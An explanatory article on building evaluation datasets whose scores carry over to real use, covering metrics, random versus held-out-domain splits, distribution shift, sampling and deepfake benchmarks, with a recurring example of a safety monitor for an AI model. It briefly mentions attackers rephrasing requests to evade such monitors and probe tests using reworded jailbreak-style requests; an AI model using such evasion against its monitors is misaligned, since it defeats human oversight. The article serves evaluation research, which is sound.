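# How to design evaluation datasets whose results can be trusted: label proportions, rare cases, domains and separate labels for each modality

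## What a test score can and cannot show

An evaluation dataset is a collection of cases that developers or reviewers use to measure how well an AI system does a task. Each case, or item, pairs an input with a label, the answer that the dataset's makers treat as correct. The system processes every input, a program or a person compares its outputs with the labels, and the score is the share of correct outputs or a related figure. Developers train the system on one set of items and measure it on a separate set, the test set. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) dates this convention to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted it for tracking progress in AI.

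People mostly want a test score so they can predict how a system will perform in real use. Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that accepts text and images, and a second system, a monitor, checks each request and flags the harmful ones. Suppose also that on the company's test set, the monitor flags 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The company already knows the right answer for every item in the test set. It wants to know how the monitor will perform on next month's real traffic, so the test result is useful only so far as it supports a claim about that traffic.

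### Four counts and the figures built on them

Suppose that the test set in the invented example holds 2,000 requests, half of them harmful. The monitor's decisions then fall into four cells.

| Invented counts | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Each of these measures uses a single row of the table. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 900 out of 920, or 97.8%. It uses a column, which includes requests from both rows, so it falls when harmful requests make up a smaller share of the data, even if the monitor has not changed.

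F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 93.8%. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so excellent precision cannot fully make up for poor recall. F1 does not count the 980 harmless requests that the monitor correctly left alone, and, like precision, it changes with the share of harmful items.

All of these figures describe the monitor at one threshold. Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5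 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The table gives a rough AUROC if a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0. There are a million ways to pair one harmful request with one harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in 882,000 of the pairs, the two tie in 116,000, and the harmless one scores higher in 2,000. Adding half the ties to the first number gives an AUROC of 0.94. A high AUROC does not show whether the company has chosen a sensible threshold, so the company also needs recall and the false positive rate.

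### What a random split measures

A test set is a finite sample, so chance alone makes its scores uncertain. If the 1,000 harmful requests in the invented example were a random draw from all harmful requests that users send, a recall of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92%. With only 100 harmful requests, the interval would be about 84% to 96%.

The width of the interval depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark (a public test with a standard way of scoring). "Generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider set of similar questions, and its intervals are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were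 included in the test. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The company with the monitor needs an estimate of generalized accuracy.

A developer usually gathers one collection of labelled items, shuffles it, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains why this works when it works. If training and test items come independently from the same distribution, any correlation that held in training will hold again in the test, and the test score is a fair estimate of performance on further draws from that distribution. The score is not guaranteed to be a fair estimate for data from any other distribution. If the company copied all its harmful requests from one web forum, a random split would measure only how well the monitor handles requests from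 that forum.

An experiment close to the invented example shows roughly how large the problem can be. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using a language model's internal activations as it read each prompt. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. With one language model, the AUROC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.997 on the datasets' own held-out test portions. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the classifier went from ordering about 4 in every 1,000 malicious-benign pairs wrongly to about 88. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

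The drop in accuracy also varied widely between datasets. When the classifier was trained without any examples from the dataset being tested, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. (Fomin computed the two accuracies for each dataset on different pools of prompts, so the differences are approximate.) Scores on the random split are probably higher partly because of shortcuts, which are features that let the classifier predict the label without the ability being tested. Leaving out datasets is also an imperfect substitute for testing on real traffic. Fomin points out that this method understates the problem if the datasets share a methodology, and that it can err in either direction if they don't resemble what users send.

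Random splits also overstate a system's performance when test items are closely related to training items. *ReLaG* (2026), which presents a method for splitting data whose items have hidden relations, includes a test on peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins) and uses a simulated "production" dataset to represent later use. Under a random split, 98.4% of the test items had a close relative in the training data, and the model's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.86 on the test set but only 0.74 in production. When the split took these relations into account, test and production results nearly matched. A monitor's test score could be inflated in the same way if users send one harmful request many times in slightly different words, since a random split would put versions of it in both the training and test sets.

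Random splits can inflate scores, and they may also favour the wrong system in a comparison. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports results for 112 trained configurations of a model. Their median precision, averaged over classes, was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on devices absent from training and 0.532 on people absent from training. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, higher random-split scores tended to go with lower scores on new devices and new people (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65). A developer who chose the configuration with the highest random-split score would have tended to get a worse model for actual use. This is one application, and the reversal may not occur elsewhere, but the paper's policy of reporting the random-split score as an upper bound seems sensible.

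### New cases, new domains and altered inputs

"Generalisation" can mean several abilities. A random split tests generalisation to new cases of the same kind. Generalising to new domains is harder. A domain is a source or setting with its own kind of data, such as a website, a hospital, a language or a product. Robustness to altered inputs is the ability to handle the same case after a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrased request or a slightly blurred image. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically shifted language models' scores.

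Success on one kind of new data is weak evidence of success on another. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who collected ten datasets with real changes of setting in *WILDS*, cite earlier findings that models can withstand image corruptions and still fail on a new dataset. Success in one new domain also doesn't guarantee success in the next. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tracked language models during training and compared their performance on several test sets from outside the training distribution. Results rose and fell together for some pairs of test sets but moved in opposite directions for others.

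The choice of split therefore decides which kind of generalisation a developer measures. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reached this view in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* after reviewing 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024, and add that no split is right for every purpose. For the monitor, new cases of the same kind and new domains both matter, because most of next month's traffic will resemble this month's but some will not. Altered inputs also matter because people trying to get past the monitor will rephrase text and crop images until they succeed.

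A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it is later used on. The joint distribution of inputs *x* and labels *y* can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y)P(x | y) = P(x)P(y | x), and statisticians classify shifts by which factor changes. The first three rows below follow the definitions in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), and the fourth follows Koh and colleagues, who treat a population as a weighted mixture of domains.

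| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The share of each class, P(y) | The cases within each class, P(x given y) | Harmful requests become rarer but look as before |
| Input shift (covariate shift) | The mix of inputs, P(x) | The right label for a given input, P(y given x) | Users send more screenshots and less typed text |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given input, P(y given x) | The mix of inputs, P(x) | The company bans requests that it used to allow |
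| Subgroup shift | The weight of each subgroup in the mixture | The cases within each subgroup | Requests in Spanish grow from a small part of the traffic to a large one |

The kind of shift determines which test results still hold. Under pure label shift, the monitor's recall and false positive rate stay the same, because each describes a single class, but its precision changes. Under concept shift, some of the old test labels are now wrong, and the company has to relabel. Real changes usually involve more than one kind of shift. For example, if Spanish requests are more often harmful than English ones, growth in Spanish traffic also raises the overall share of harmful requests.

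Subgroup shift is easy to miss because an average can hide low accuracy in one group. For a classifier of toxic online comments, Koh and colleagues found 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst group, where the groups depended on the demographic identities mentioned in the comments. The average for such a system can stay high until the weak group makes up more of the data. Moving to a domain missing from the training data can also lower accuracy sharply. A model that detects tumours in tissue slides scored 93.2% on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on slides from another hospital.

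Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped a lot, so these falls are not typical. They list others, including one for sentiment in Yelp reviews, in which a real change of place, time or users did little harm. They warn that a lower score in a new domain may mean only that the cases there are harder. For instance, wheat heads are difficult to pick out in a densely planted field, even for a model trained on such fields. To separate this difficulty from the effect of changing domains, an evaluator can add some data from the new domain to the training set and see how much of the gap closes.

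### Whether the test measures the right thing

A score can carry over to new data and still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Hafner and colleagues remark in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that racing someone at sudoku is a poor way to find out who is more intelligent, however carefully the race is run. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it claims to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks whether solving mathematics olympiad problems captures all the components of reasoning, and only those. If every harmful image in the monitor's test set shows a weapon, 90% recall is evidence about how well it spots weapons, but little evidence about how well it spots fraud or self-harm. The monitor may well also be flagging harmless images of kitchen knives.

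The broadest evidence on how often benchmark makers attend to validity comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from the 2018–2024 proceedings of six leading conferences to 2,189, a language model screened these down to 522, and the experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric, and the authors' claims. Validity can fail at any step from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school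 mathematics but a less secure test of "logical reasoning" at large.

Their findings on sampling bear most directly on dataset design. Convenience sampling means taking items because they are readily to hand. It was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and another 27.0% used it as part of their strategy, which makes 39.3% in all. The paper's recommendations later give 27.0% as the share that used convenience sampling, with no mention of the first group; the fuller statement in the results is the one to rely on. Random sampling from a defined set of possible items featured in 17.1% of the benchmarks. (Here too the wording varies, and the recommendations describe the 17.1% as random or stratified, which would include separate draws from defined subgroups.)

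Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, to illustrate the problem with choosing test questions because they are easy to obtain. The contest's setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so scores on a benchmark that reuses the questions will not predict how well a model performs on larger numbers. Similarly, a company that builds its test set from harmful requests its users reported will learn mainly about the kinds of harm that users notice and bother to report.

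Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that without these, readers often cannot tell whether a reported difference is real or noise. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, though an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Comparisons with practice were much rarer. The reviewers classed 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves but recorded only 23 whose authors compared their results with those from a more realistic setting.

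These percentages are somewhat less precise than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, with a mean of .524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what random answers would produce. The kappa was only .122 for the sampling method and .305 for the evidence of validity. The sampling figures in particular are better read as "a large minority used convenience samples and few sampled at random" than as exact shares. Bean and colleagues count the sampling method among the questions that require interpretation, and they take the low agreement there as a sign that the questionnaire's definitions could be improved.

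Safety benchmarks have related weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only risks that their makers had defined in advance. About 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. This last weakness would be easy to fix. One paragraph in a monitor's test report, listing the harms missing from the test set, would stop a buyer from assuming that 90% recall means the monitor catches 90% of all harms.

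Both reviews classify what authors wrote, and neither reran the benchmarks it covered with better samples. They therefore cannot show how many published scores are misleading, or by how much, or whether randomly sampled benchmarks predict real use better than those built from convenience samples. Some authors may have run checks they didn't report. Bean and colleagues excluded benchmarks that require audio or video, and their search missed tests that companies release without a conference paper. Measuring the error for a particular detector requires testing it in two ways and comparing the scores, as Fomin did for malicious prompts.

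## Choosing the sources and domains of the test items

A test score supports a claim about a population, meaning all the cases the claim covers, so builders should describe that population before they collect any items. In the invented example, "requests to the assistant" is too vague. A usable description states what counts as one case (a single request or a whole conversation), which products, users and languages it includes, and which period it covers. "All requests with text, an image or both that users of the phone app send in any language between January and March" would be specific enough. From that description, a reviewer can see that English requests from the company's website are the wrong test set.

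The next step is to list the sources that could represent this population and note what each one misses. The company's logs come closest, but they cover last quarter's users, and privacy rules may block access to some of them. Hired testers can write attacks that no user has tried yet, but the attacks will reflect the testers' style and assumptions about what attackers want. Public datasets are cheap and come with labels, but the language model behind the monitor may have been trained on them. Survey statisticians call the cases that a sampler can reach the sampling frame, and even careful sampling cannot include cases outside it.

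Published datasets often leave this information out. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers had presented them as diverse. They found five main ways of collecting data: reusing older datasets, capturing material in the physical world, generating it synthetically, scraping the web, and paying crowdworkers. Of the 21 datasets captured in the physical world, 13 lacked information on who collected the data, where and when. Of all the papers, 74.8% did not discuss the drawbacks of their method, though every method has some. Search engines tend to return typical views of a thing, and keeping only the items annotators agree on removes still more of the unusual ones. Synthetic data gives the builder control, but it may differ from real data in ways that matter for the system under test.

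### Ways of drawing the items

A builder who has settled on a source still has to decide how items get from the source into the test set.

| Method | How it works | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every case in the frame has the same chance of selection | The score carries over to the whole frame, with a margin of error that anyone can calculate | It finds few rare cases |
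| Stratified | The builder divides the frame into defined subgroups (strata) and draws at random within each | Every subgroup has enough cases for its own score | The builder must know each case's subgroup before drawing, and must weight the results afterwards |
| Rule-based | A fixed rule, such as a keyword or a date, selects the cases | Other people can repeat the selection exactly | It misses whatever the rule misses |
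| Targeted | An expert picks cases that probe particular weaknesses | It exposes failures with few items | The score describes no natural population |
| Convenience | The builder takes what is at hand | It is fast and cheap, which suits a pilot | Nobody can say what the score represents |

Random and stratified sampling are the only methods in the table that support a numerical claim about the frame, but the review by Bean and colleagues found that a large minority of language-model benchmarks rely at least partly on convenience samples. Rule-based selection can look more rigorous than it is. Zhao and colleagues describe datasets of offensive language built by selecting texts that contained slurs or swear words. Such a rule misses offensive remarks that use polite words, and it can include harmless uses of a term that is an insult only in some contexts. If a company built a test set by searching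 its logs for the word "bomb", keyword filters would do very well on it.

Targeted sampling is useful when the builder says that the sample is targeted. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 hand-picked images to test detectors of deepfakes, which are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. The images cover eight families of hard cases, including near-duplicate face swaps and real photographs retouched with a phone's AI editor. The set can show which kinds of image a detector gets wrong, but not how often the detector will fail in use, because nobody knows how common the eight families are. Only 21 of the images are real, so one extra mistake on a real image raises the false positive rate by almost five percentage points. The other 79 are fake, so a program that always answers "fake" has an accuracy of 79%.

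Pirogov and Artemev (2025), of the identity-verification firm Sumsub, made more than 500,000 deepfake images for *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*. They swapped faces between photographs in three public collections, then compressed, shrank or enhanced the results, as fraudsters do. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUROC above 0.60. Constructing the items lets a tester compare the same image before and after compression, which collected data rarely allows. But all the swaps come from two programs, so the results give little evidence of how detectors perform on images from other programs. An evaluator would learn more about that from a few hundred images from each of twenty programs.

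The company should use a random sample of requests to estimate how well the monitor will perform on next month's traffic, and should score a targeted set of difficult requests separately. If it pooled the two, the combined score would depend on how many difficult requests the experts had time to write.

### Turning "diverse" into attributes that can be counted

Zhao and colleagues argue that "diverse" has no agreed meaning in machine learning, although builders commonly use the word to defend their test sets. Dataset makers have applied it to weather, clothing, verbs, ethnicity, forms of conversation and the personalities of annotators. Only 52.9% of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. Makers also measure the same attribute differently. Two of the datasets are described as having diverse weather, but one uses nine weather categories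 and the other uses three.

Their remedy comes from measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with quantities nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political trust. The builder defines the concept, chooses observable indicators for it, and then checks whether the indicators are reliable and valid. One of their better examples is "geodiversity". The makers of one dataset had noticed that earlier collections over-represented America and Europe and that classifiers did worse on images from elsewhere. They defined diversity by geographical location and employed photographers across 63 countries, so a reader can check their claim by counting the countries in the dataset.

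Zhao and colleagues work through the method on Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million images with 1.1 billion masks (outlines of the objects in them). Its makers describe it as geographically diverse and as varied in the objects it shows. These are the indicators behind the two descriptions:

| Attribute | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Country | A program that recognises place names reads the image's caption |
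| Socioeconomic status | The World Bank's income category for that country |
| Object size | The square root of the mask's area divided by the image's area |
| Complexity of shape | One minus the mask's area divided by the area of its convex hull (the tightest outline without dents) |
| Objects per image | The number of masks |

Zhao and colleagues praise the clarity of these definitions but find gaps. The caption reader can confuse Georgia the country with Georgia the US state. A count by country hides differences within countries, so a hundred photographs of one tourist district would count as coverage of the whole country. A third party supplied the images, and nobody has published the instructions its photographers received. Readers therefore can't tell whether the variety came from deliberate sampling or from the dataset's size, so they don't know whether a smaller dataset built the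 same way would also be varied.

One way to check reliability is to collect the data again by the same procedure and see whether the mix of attributes is the same. A different mix doesn't always indicate a faulty procedure, since an election can change what people post within weeks. To check validity, Zhao and colleagues suggest training a model on the new dataset and testing it on an established one said to have the same kind of diversity, then doing the reverse. Similar scores within and across the datasets suggest that the two contain a similar range of data. This works only if both use the same set of labels. In 48.5% of the datasets they reviewed, they found the more common practice of showing that some model performs well on the new data. They warn against this because a model can do well by using shortcuts in the data.

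The review covers only papers up to September 2022 and datasets that claimed diversity, so its percentages don't describe datasets in general. Zhao and colleagues concede that documentation takes a lot of work and earns little credit from the research community. Even a short list of attributes helps a lot, however, and they advise against trying to cover every dimension. The company with the monitor might pick language, type of image (photograph, screenshot, drawing or document), whether the image contains writing, and the length of the conversation. In the test report, a table of how many test items fall under each value would then replace the word "diverse", and its empty cells would show which kinds of items the 90% recall wasn't measured on.

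### Keeping whole domains out of training

A varied test set can still overstate performance if the training data came from the same sources. The standard precaution is leave-one-domain-out testing, as in Fomin's method of leaving out one prompt dataset at a time. This requires the builder to record the domain of every item, such as the website it came from. The builder must not use the held-out domain to choose the model's settings or threshold, and should test on it only once. The builder should also report the result for every domain, not just the average.

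The training and test data must have no domains in common. A random split usually breaks this rule because it puts items from the same website in both sets.

Builders have to decide which grouping to keep together. WILDS, a collection from Koh and colleagues, was an influential attempt to take these groupings from real applications. Earlier benchmarks had mostly relied on artificial changes, such as recolouring handwritten digits or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Koh and colleagues consulted specialists in each field and split the data to reflect problems that arise in that field. A model that names the animals in wildlife photographs is tested on images from cameras absent from training, and its F1 (averaged over species) falls from 47.0 to 31.0. A model that completes code is tested on new repositories, and its accuracy on method and class names falls from 75.4% to 67.9%.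 A model that classifies land use in satellite images is tested on later years than those in training and scored on the region of the world where it does worst.

The land-use example combines a split by time with a check on subgroups, and a company could do the same with its monitor. Training on requests from before a certain date and testing on later ones imitates real use more closely than any other split, since every deployed system meets only the future. All requests from one user should also fall on the same side of the split. Otherwise the monitor may recognise a user's habits of phrasing instead of the harm. (The same image can also turn up on both sides with different captions, a problem that belongs with the checks for shortcuts.)

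The number of domains matters as much as the number of items. The tumour dataset in WILDS has 455,954 image patches from only five hospitals, and the headline result comes from a single test hospital. A confidence interval based on the patches would be very narrow, but it would not show how well a model would perform at a sixth hospital. The wildlife dataset draws on 323 cameras, which gives a much better idea of how results vary from one camera to the next. If the company can afford to label 5,000 more requests, it will usually learn more about new sources by taking them from fifty sources than by taking them all from one.

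Held-out domains lose their value when developers use them to make choices about a model. Researchers had tested their methods for handling new domains under inconsistent conditions, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test bed called DomainBed from seven datasets. They found that carefully implemented standard training matched or beat the specialised methods on every dataset. They argue that a method is incomplete unless its inventors state how to choose among versions of the trained model. *WILDS* keeps a separate group of domains for such choices, and its photographs for training, tuning and final testing come from three different sets of cameras.

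Large pretrained models create a form of data leakage that is harder to prevent. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of the task requires an unseen test domain but does not mention the data used to pretrain the model. If the language model inside the monitor read a web forum during pretraining, it has still seen that forum's text even when the forum and its labels are removed from the monitor's own training data. Testing on requests written after the language model's training ended avoids most of this problem.

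In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) applied several of these ideas to a monitor much like the invented one. They trained probes, small classifiers that, like Fomin's, work on a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Part of their harmless training data was random traffic from one Gemini-based Google product. The harmless traffic for setting the threshold and for the final test came from a different product. The harmless requests used to set the threshold had nothing to do with coding, while those in the final test were all about coding, which is easier to mistake for hacking. Some types of input, including very long prompts and requests reworded to slip past safeguards, appeared only in the final test.

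This design tests whether a threshold chosen on one kind of traffic still works on another, which a random split would not test. It has two weaknesses as a model for other datasets. First, the builders made the long harmless prompts by adding program code to coding requests from the short harmless test set, so the two sets share content, and an unusual batch of requests would distort both scores. Second, security experts selected some of the attacks and the builders generated the rest, so the estimates of missed attacks depend on how well the experts and the generator imitated real attackers, while the estimates of false positives rest partly on real traffic.

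### Deepfake-Eval-2024: letting users find the items

A builder can collect items that people have come across instead of imagining what attackers produce. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for deepfakes. Most of its items came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where people could submit a link or a file to find out whether it was fake. Journalists and fact-checkers used the site from April 2024, and the general public from September. Users of the social network X could also tag a bot, and the team added posts that Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It includes 52 languages, although 78.7% of it is in English.

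Chandra and colleagues say a representative benchmark should contain real and fake items that people find hard to classify, include all the popular techniques for making deepfakes, and be as varied as the media people share online. To support the third criterion, they count websites and languages and estimate the apparent ethnicity of the people shown in a 10% sample. For the other two, they rely mainly on inference, reasoning that users mostly submitted things they couldn't judge for themselves and that a sample of what was circulating must include every common technique. The paper doesn't break the items down by technique, and its table comparing image datasets gives the number of techniques only as "many". By the standard of Zhao and colleagues, the dataset has good indicators for language and source and weak ones for difficulty and technique. The team also removed images and videos without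 photorealistic faces, so the dataset doesn't cover fakes such as an altered photograph of an empty street.

Seven people labelled the items as real, fake or unknown. They searched for the original source, read articles by fact-checking organisations, and looked for typical signs of AI such as merged fingers or lips slightly out of step with the sound. The team's leader then relabelled a random sample. The table shows how often the leader's labels differed from the first ones. It also shows how three freely available detectors for each type of media performed on earlier test sets and on the new one. The AUROC figures are averages of the published results for each detector.

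| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items labelled twice | 243 | 342 | 269 |
| Labels that differed | 6.6% | 7.9% | 9% |
| Real against fake only | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Mean AUROC, earlier test sets | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mean AUROC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Average fall, as stated in the paper | 50% | 48% | 45% |

The falls are relative to the earlier score and are easy to misread, because a detector that falls by 50% from a perfect score is down to random guessing. The audio and image figures agree with the text, but the published figures for individual video detectors give an average fall of about 41%, not the stated 50%. Either way, detectors that had looked nearly perfect were close to guessing, and one audio detector scored 0.43, which is worse than chance.

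Items entered the dataset only if someone suspected them, which limits how far the result applies. The set lacks fakes so convincing that nobody questioned them, as well as the many ordinary holiday videos that nobody would think to check. Its real items are those that looked odd enough to submit. Scores on this set are a reasonable guide for a fact-checking service, whose users send in this kind of material, but a poor guide for a social network that wants to scan every upload. The detectors could do better on the social network, since most uploads are easier to classify, or they could miss the most convincing fakes entirely.

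The team also dropped every item that it labelled unknown. Nearly all disagreements between labellers, and all of those about images, were over whether the evidence was good enough to decide. Dropping the unknown items gives cleaner labels but removes many of the hardest cases, which a detector in use would still have to judge. The scores also leave out files that a detector failed to process, so different detectors faced slightly different tests. Chandra and colleagues argue from the low disagreement that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy, but this treats agreement as accuracy. Two labellers who follow the same guide and find the same misleading article will give the same wrong label.

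The audio labels favour commercial detectors in any later comparison. When the labellers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of being fake and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. The team saw no alternative, because a skilled human impressionist can sound just like a synthetic voice. As a result, a fake that commercial detectors tend to miss is less likely to be labelled "fake". Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this bias and think it probably explains why commercial products did so well on audio, where the best had an AUROC of 0.93.

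None of this accounts for the falls for video and images. Koh and colleagues asked whether the new items in their own datasets were unfamiliar or simply harder, and the same question applies here. Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. The best video detector rose from an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.82 and the best audio detector from 0.58 to 0.92, so much of the gap came from unfamiliarity. Their breakdown of errors supports this, since two of the video detectors were at first 21.3% less accurate on average on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, and retraining shrank the difference to 5.4%. Background music still cut the retrained audio detectors' accuracy by 17.94%.

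Image detectors seemed to be the exception, with accuracies of only 61% to 69% after retraining. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, showed that the retraining was partly to blame. They took the simplest of the approaches, which adds one small layer to a general-purpose vision model, and adjusted the learning rate and other settings more carefully. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, close to the 82% that they cite for the leading commercial product. With 789 test images, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so the difference between 81% and 82% means nothing. (A supplementary table in the original paper lists another commercial detector at 86%.)

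The reply corrects the claim that image detectors could learn little from the new data. It does not refute the original fall in performance, because Castaneda and colleagues trained on 1,161 images from the same collection. Their test images came from the same websites, users and year, so the 81% accuracy, compared with 61% for always answering "fake", measures how well a detector can learn this collection. A fair test of new domains would have held out whole websites or the last months of 2024.

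The newest results on the set come from Miyachi and Uys (2026), who tested their own company's product in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. BitMind's system retrains continually on new fakes, which competitors produce for a reward. A version from April 2026 had an AUROC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, against 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial products in the original study. They say they made no adjustments for individual benchmarks. They also disclose that the system catches only 24% of the fake videos at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the real ones, a weakness that is not apparent from the AUROC alone.

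These results show that detectors can now handle the 2024 items, but developers of a 2026 detector have had two years to train it on that generation of fakes and their successors. Chandra and colleagues themselves warned that such a dataset goes out of date quickly. Miyachi and Uys therefore also compared versions of their system from different dates on media from generators that were not in the oldest version's training data. The AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. Later versions may have been trained on media from some of those generators, so the rise supports updating a detector regularly but doesn't show that it can handle unfamiliar generators. Measuring that ability would require testing each version only on generators released after its training ended.

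### When familiar and new-domain accuracy rise together

There is good evidence that a random split often ranks systems in the right order, which is useful because held-out domains are expensive to collect. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many image models on familiar data and on data from a changed setting. They used variants of two standard photograph collections, an artificial task about the position of objects, and the satellite and wildlife datasets from WILDS. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models fell close to a line. Models that were better on familiar data were also better on new data, whatever their architecture, amount of training data or length of training. Accuracy was still lower on the new data, so the pattern helps in choosing a model but not in predicting its accuracy there without a test. The pattern was also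 weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the tumour dataset.

This finding seems to conflict with the worry about shortcuts. If models relied on features that fail in new domains, the models that relied on them most would do best on the original domain and worst on new ones. Many researchers took the finding as a sign that such features do little harm in practice. Another explanation, offered by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that the benchmarks don't contain the kind of change that would reveal the harm.

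Suppose one hypothetical monitor judges the content of an image and is right 80% of the time everywhere. A second checks only for the watermark of the forum that supplied most of the harmful training images, and flags any image that has it. The second monitor is right 90% of the time on the training data.

| Invented accuracy | Familiar data | New domain A | New domain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that judges content | 80% | 80% | 80% |
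| Monitor that looks for the watermark | 90% | 85% | 10% |

In domain A the watermark is slightly less informative than in the familiar data, but it still indicates harm. The watermark monitor is therefore more accurate than the content monitor on both. Monitors that combine the two kinds of evidence would fall in between, so accuracy in domain A would rise with accuracy on familiar data, along the usual line. An evaluator who relied on this result would pick the watermark monitor, which is the wrong choice wherever the watermark is misleading. In domain B, for example, the watermark appears mostly on harmless images, perhaps because the forum's members have stopped posting harmful ones, and the content monitor is more accurate. Testing in domain A can't show whether a monitor recognizes harmful content or relies on the watermark, because the shortcut still works there.

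In general, a test of whether a system depends on a shortcut needs a domain that reverses the relation between the shortcut and the label, or weakens it so much that using the shortcut lowers accuracy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper, states a condition of this type and derives that benchmarks which meet it do not show a strong positive relation between accuracy on familiar domains and accuracy on new ones. A benchmark that does show this relation therefore fails the condition and is unsuitable for this test. Salaudeen and colleagues call such benchmarks misspecified and find that most of the leading ones show the relation.

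Experiments with deliberate shortcuts support the argument. In one well-known dataset, experimenters colour handwritten digits so that colour strongly predicts the label in two domains and predicts it in the opposite direction in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports tests in which ordinary methods kept high accuracy in the first two domains but did poorly in the third. Reporting only the average over the three held-out domains would have hidden this failure. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports the same failure for medical data with an artificial shortcut. When the shortcut was very strong, models trained in the standard way did worse than chance once the experimenters reversed it, and methods designed for new domains helped only a little.

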